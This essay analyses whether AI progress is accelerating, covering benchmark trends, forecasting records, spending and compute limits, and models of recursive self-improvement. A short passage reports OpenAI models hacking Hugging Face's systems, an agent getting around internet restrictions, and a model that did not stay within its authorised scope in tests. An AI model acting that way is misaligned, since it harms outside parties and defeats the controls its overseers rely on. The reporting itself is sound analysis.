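On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

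The test was also better at finding acceleration than a slowdown, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling and only the two that can split the data into separate lines allow growth to slow. Its result is good evidence that progress sped up around the end of 2024, but the test was not designed to detect the start of a plateau.

A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, points to a further acceleration. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that, on tasks that are easy to measure, its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the result. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards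 Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the result but notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the rate of improvement. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals.

### Slower progress on real work

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks exaggerate both the level of AI capability and how fast it grows. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff give them. He calculates from these data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

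This is the best recent evidence for slower progress, but it too has weaknesses. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and the record covers only four months. Staff also choose which tasks to give the models, and if they give better models harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will understate the improvement. METR avoids that problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but fixed tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

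### How long an unexplained trend should last

If the curves can't show when growth will end, a forecaster can fall back on Lindy's law, as Astral Codex Ten recommends, and expect the trend to last about as long again. Suppose someone comes upon a trend at a random moment, when a share u of its total life has passed and every value of u is equally likely. If the trend is a years old, its total life is a/u. It will last at least d more years if u is less than a/(a + d), so

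chance of ending within d years = 1 - a/(a + d)

The essay's 22% chance that the AI trend will end within two years is 1 - 7/9. In 1932 the run of great discoveries in physics was 37 years old, so the same formula gives a 12% chance (1 - 37/42) that it would end within five years. By most measures that historians and economists have used, it ended almost immediately.

That does not refute the rule, because events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, and people remember 1932 partly because the run ended. The answer also depends on what counts as the trend. If the run continued until physicists completed the Standard Model in the 1970s, it lasted about another forty years, close to the rule's middle estimate of 37.

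The starting date matters even more for AI. The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, but it dates AI progress from 2019. If Epoch AI is right, the trend changed shape in late 2024, so the current trend is about two years old. The rule then gives a 50% chance (1 - 2/4) of another change within the next two years. That change could be a further acceleration, since the rule does not predict its direction.

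The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about causes. By 2001, processor clock speeds had been rising for at least 23 years, so the rule would have given the rise a 15% chance of ending within four years. Pat Gelsinger calculated that year that heat would cause trouble by 2005, and he was right.

### The accuracy of recent forecasts

Most experts who have forecast AI benchmark results in recent years underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to forecast several benchmarks. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Two companies' models reached it in July 2025. For MATH, a benchmark of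 competition mathematics, the experts gave a 21% chance to the result that models later achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9%. In 2026 the institute concluded that the typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters who started from a measured trend came closer but also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. By early March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour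 tasks after ten more months of progress.

Others have expected too much. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, had models scoring 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of that August, but the best actual score was about 75%. Commenters on tdo's post noted that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and one commenter could not see how any model would be eight times better within the year. None was, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in the spring of 2026, a few months behind the curve.

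The scenario's later forecasts are further from what has happened. According to Naam, models in the scenario could complete tasks by late 2026 that take people months. By one estimate, based on Anthropic's internal index, the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. Going from 40 hours to 160 would take two more doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace.

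## Whether the causes of past slowdowns apply to AI

AI capability curves don't show a slowdown, but processor clock speeds didn't either until shortly before they stopped rising. Foreseeing that limit required a calculation about heat. Checking whether each of the six causes that slowed other fields applies to AI might give a similar warning. Unlike the products of those fields, AI can do some of the research that improves it.

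### Training data and answers a computer can check

Language models first learn from existing text, and people write new text far more slowly than companies add computers, so training data could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports two views of how much this would matter. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, and that some improvements to data, such as filtering out bad text, can happen only once. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

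Companies can also make new data in fields where a computer can check the answers. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming as examples. In these fields a program can generate unlimited problems and check the attempts almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in such fields and thinks it already has in games. No program can check judgments about what a customer wants or which research project is worth starting, so progress there may be slower.

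AI research has easy and hard problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but people still have to pick the rest.

METR tested this on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. A 33-fold gain is about 350 gains of 1%, so the work took roughly 5,600 hours, or nearly three years full-time. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four more 1% gains, and the models contributed little. But they started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so most of the easy gains were gone.

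### Physical limits and the limits of a method

Nobody has found a ceiling on what AI software can do. Cunningham and colleagues measure effective computation, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The ECI has risen by about 6.5 points each time effective computation grew by a factor of e, or 2.72, and this rate has looked nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. By the rule of thumb that five points double a model's time horizon, each doubling needs exp(5/6.5), or about 2.2, times as much effective computation. The computation needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of doublings, but the formula sets no upper limit on the time horizon.

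Some parts of the process do have limits. If software uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, better software can at most double that speed. Improving one part also helps less and less if the others stay the same. If training has two steps that each cost $50 million, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", which end when the remaining steps account for most of the cost.

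The method may also have a limit, as the propeller did. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that systems trained mainly on text lack the working model of the physical world they would need for planning. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. He has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data.

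Naam accepts some of these criticisms. He notes that even the best models need far more training data than people, struggle to learn from continuing experience, and fail at some tasks that people find easy. But LeCun and Marcus argue from weaknesses in the method, not from a trend, so their arguments don't imply when measured progress should slow. Models have kept improving on benchmarks despite these weaknesses. If LeCun is right, AI may become superhuman at mathematics and programming and still need a different method for much other work.

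### Experiments that need large machines

Most experiments in AI research are training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computation on experiments and 10% on training final models. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, which is much cheaper than building a particle accelerator.

Small tests can mislead, however. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for the largest. Some improvements therefore seem to pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which C is capability, A the efficiency of the algorithms and T the computation used in training:

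C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more computers. Particle physicists similarly have theories they can't test without a larger accelerator. So far computation has become cheaper much faster than accelerators have, but if that changed, AI companies could also end up with more ideas than they can test.

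Experiments outside the computer are harder to speed up. A drug trial takes months or years no matter how quickly AI designed the drug, and a robot has to handle real objects in real time. These delays limit how fast AI can learn slow physical or commercial work, unless that work can be simulated accurately. They do not limit progress in programming or mathematics in the same way.

### How long spending can keep growing

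AI companies have increased every research input very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. The world's AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would need more people than the American workforce within twelve years.

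Money is a nearer limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. The planned spending is about 0.6% of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. The table assumes that the companies' spending keeps growing by 77% a year while world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

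| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 23% |

The world now invests about a quarter of its output in total, including houses, roads and factories. Spending therefore can't keep growing at 77% a year until 2033, and it would probably have to slow well before then. The calculation leaves out other companies and counts some spending unrelated to AI, but at this growth rate, even a twofold error in the starting figure moves the limit by little more than a year.

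Electricity use points to a similar conclusion. Even if chips did 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, a 3.3-fold yearly rise in computing capacity would multiply power use by about 2.4 a year, or about seventyfold in five years.

The ECI figures suggest how much a slower rise in computation would matter. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If the computation used in training grows 4.5-fold a year, the expected rise in the ECI is

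6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 16.9 points a year

The estimated ECI rise of 16.9 points a year is slightly above the actual 14 to 16. Computation accounts for 9.8 points and algorithms for 7.1. If training computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the ECI would rise by about 7 points a year, and time horizons would double every eight months or so instead of every four. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have less computation for experiments. Without some other source of progress, reaching the limit on spending would slow AI progress considerably but not stop it.

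The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, partly because he thinks one source of recent gains was temporary. Companies improved reasoning models by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. When this practice took 1% of the training computation, increasing it tenfold raised the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord's argument assumes that companies have nearly finished the expansion that added little to total computation, and that they won't find another like it. Todd made a similar point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought a jump in benchmark scores in early 2026 might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that companies couldn't sustain.

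### Learning without decades of training

The burden of knowledge should matter much less for AI than for people. A physicist needs more than twenty years of education, and nobody can copy that knowledge into another person. A company can train a model within months and run thousands of copies, each with some knowledge of nearly every field. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

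People still have to understand what the agents produce. Anthropic says each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to its products in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck there. If review takes 10% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project gets only ten times faster. Anthropic could let AI review the code too, but that would make the work harder for people to control.

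### Customers, regulation and the pauses of 2026

Demand for AI has been strong so far. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still provide most of the money the developers spend. The effect on customers is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. A 0.8% gain in world output in 2030 would be worth about $1.2 trillion, far less than the $7.1 trillion that the four companies would spend that year on the present trend. The executives may be too pessimistic, but spending can't grow at this pace for long unless customers gain much more than the executives expect.

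Local opposition has also delayed construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because Americans objected to them. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 12% of what the four largest spenders planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Safety problems led to the first significant pauses in development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The August pause lasted two weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in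 internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Such pauses are too short to show in the curves. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about 0.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. A shelved release affects the public measurements more than the research, because the company can keep using the model or what it learned from it.

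A long, coordinated slowdown would be different. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR's study of Anthropic, which ended on 29 October, still found that the company's models were improving fast. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that even halving the pace would only delay a given level of capability, for instance from 2028 to 2030. A two-year delay is still a large error for a forecast.

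### When the product does the research

None of the earlier fields had a product that could replace its researchers. A faster aircraft did not design the next one, but a better AI model can help to build its successor. In the growth model, g is the growth rate of knowledge, A, and S is research input. Suppose that AI does so much of the research that S rises in proportion to A, so that S = kA. Then

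g = c × S^a × A^(-b) = c × k^a × A^(a - b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, and slows if a is less than b. If a = 1, each doubling of A makes growth 1.7 times as fast when b = 0.2, the value for computer chips, but cuts growth to a quarter of its previous rate when b = 3, the value for crop yields. Automating research therefore leads to runaway progress only if the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI rises slowly enough to keep b below a.

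Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in terms of things that companies could measure. They call it self-sustaining acceleration when progress speeds up without any additional people or computers. It requires

a/b × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithms become e times as efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set a/b at 1. The condition then requires r to exceed 0.15, or 15% per point. At the recent pace, research productivity would have to double about every four months.

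Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r has been about 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's self-reported figure is probably too high.

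The table repeats the calculation for other productivity gains. The strength of the loop, r × 6.5, is the size of each further improvement in algorithms as a share of the one before it. At a strength of 0.56, a gain of 100 leads to a further 56, then 32, and so on, for a total of 229. The last column shows each total divided by 100.

| Rise in productivity over 16 points | r | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress compared with no feedback |
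|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | keeps accelerating |

A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still double the pace of algorithmic progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a measure that, like an epidemic's reproduction number, has a threshold of 1. It adds that AI research could pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, because the effects take several development cycles to build up.

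The result is very sensitive to a/b. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, a/b would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. But tenfold progress in algorithms and 4.5-fold growth in computation would together raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, well above the actual rate. Either the tenfold estimate is too high or training computation has grown much more slowly since 2024 than before.

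In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They describe several bottlenecks that could end one but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### The dispute over how strong the loop is

Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The formula above gives a similar answer if AI has made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, the lowest figure in a METR survey of technical workers. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts workers' estimates of their own productivity.

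Naam's best evidence is again OpenAI's own record of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures were independent and the models never corrected them, they would complete twenty such tasks in a row only 5% of the time. Naam concludes that AI is far from running research projects that take people weeks. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimate that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, with each unit of progress requiring more resources than the last.

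The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite, in passages quoted by Noahpinion. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving, OpenAI says, a famous unsolved problem within about three years. Researchers can check whether a new training method works, so models can practise AI research as they practise mathematics. He adds that an AI researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much each week. His argument depends on there being enough computation for all the experiments, and on the important questions in AI research being as easy to check as a proof.

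Anthropic's figures show that its research is being automated quickly but not fully. The company rates its research tasks on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for fully autonomous AI. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when more than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. Anthropic reported these ratings itself and used its own models to make them. The ratings also don't measure how much faster research became, because supervising an agent takes time and the agents may be doing the easier tasks.

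In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Zvi notes that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, estimated about 1.7, and in November METR estimated 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's range includes both a doubling and Anthropic's lower figures, so the estimates conflict less than they appear to.

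METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the study. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

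The highest figure comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain would just reach the threshold if the model were 16 ECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is almost certainly further ahead, so the gain per point is smaller. However, staff had reported a gain only half as large a few months earlier, so the loop may be getting stronger.

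Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He said AI is speeding up research, but it is hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He defended Anthropic's redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

### What the faster forecasts rely on

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers three futures: progress stalls, AI makes research far more efficient under human direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no curve has flattened so far, but this is weak evidence because S-curves give so little warning before they flatten. The growing share of research that Claude does is a better reason to doubt a stall, though only if the remaining human work doesn't limit the overall pace. Anthropic co-founder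 Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also relies on two assumptions: that time horizons will keep doubling about every four months, and that AI that can do long programming tasks will also speed up the rest of AI research. METR's study of Anthropic partly supports the second assumption, and Zvi thinks the study puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with models' results on OpenAI's own research tasks and finds it far too optimistic. The scenario implied that by July 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 11 hours, roughly 44 times as long as the tasks they managed at OpenAI.

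Even if AI does all the research, its capabilities may not grow towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this can happen only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. Each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

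Companies' recent statements suggest that they expect the loop to strengthen. According to a personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up model training and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. The post also reports that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Both are the companies' own assessments, and neither includes a value for r.
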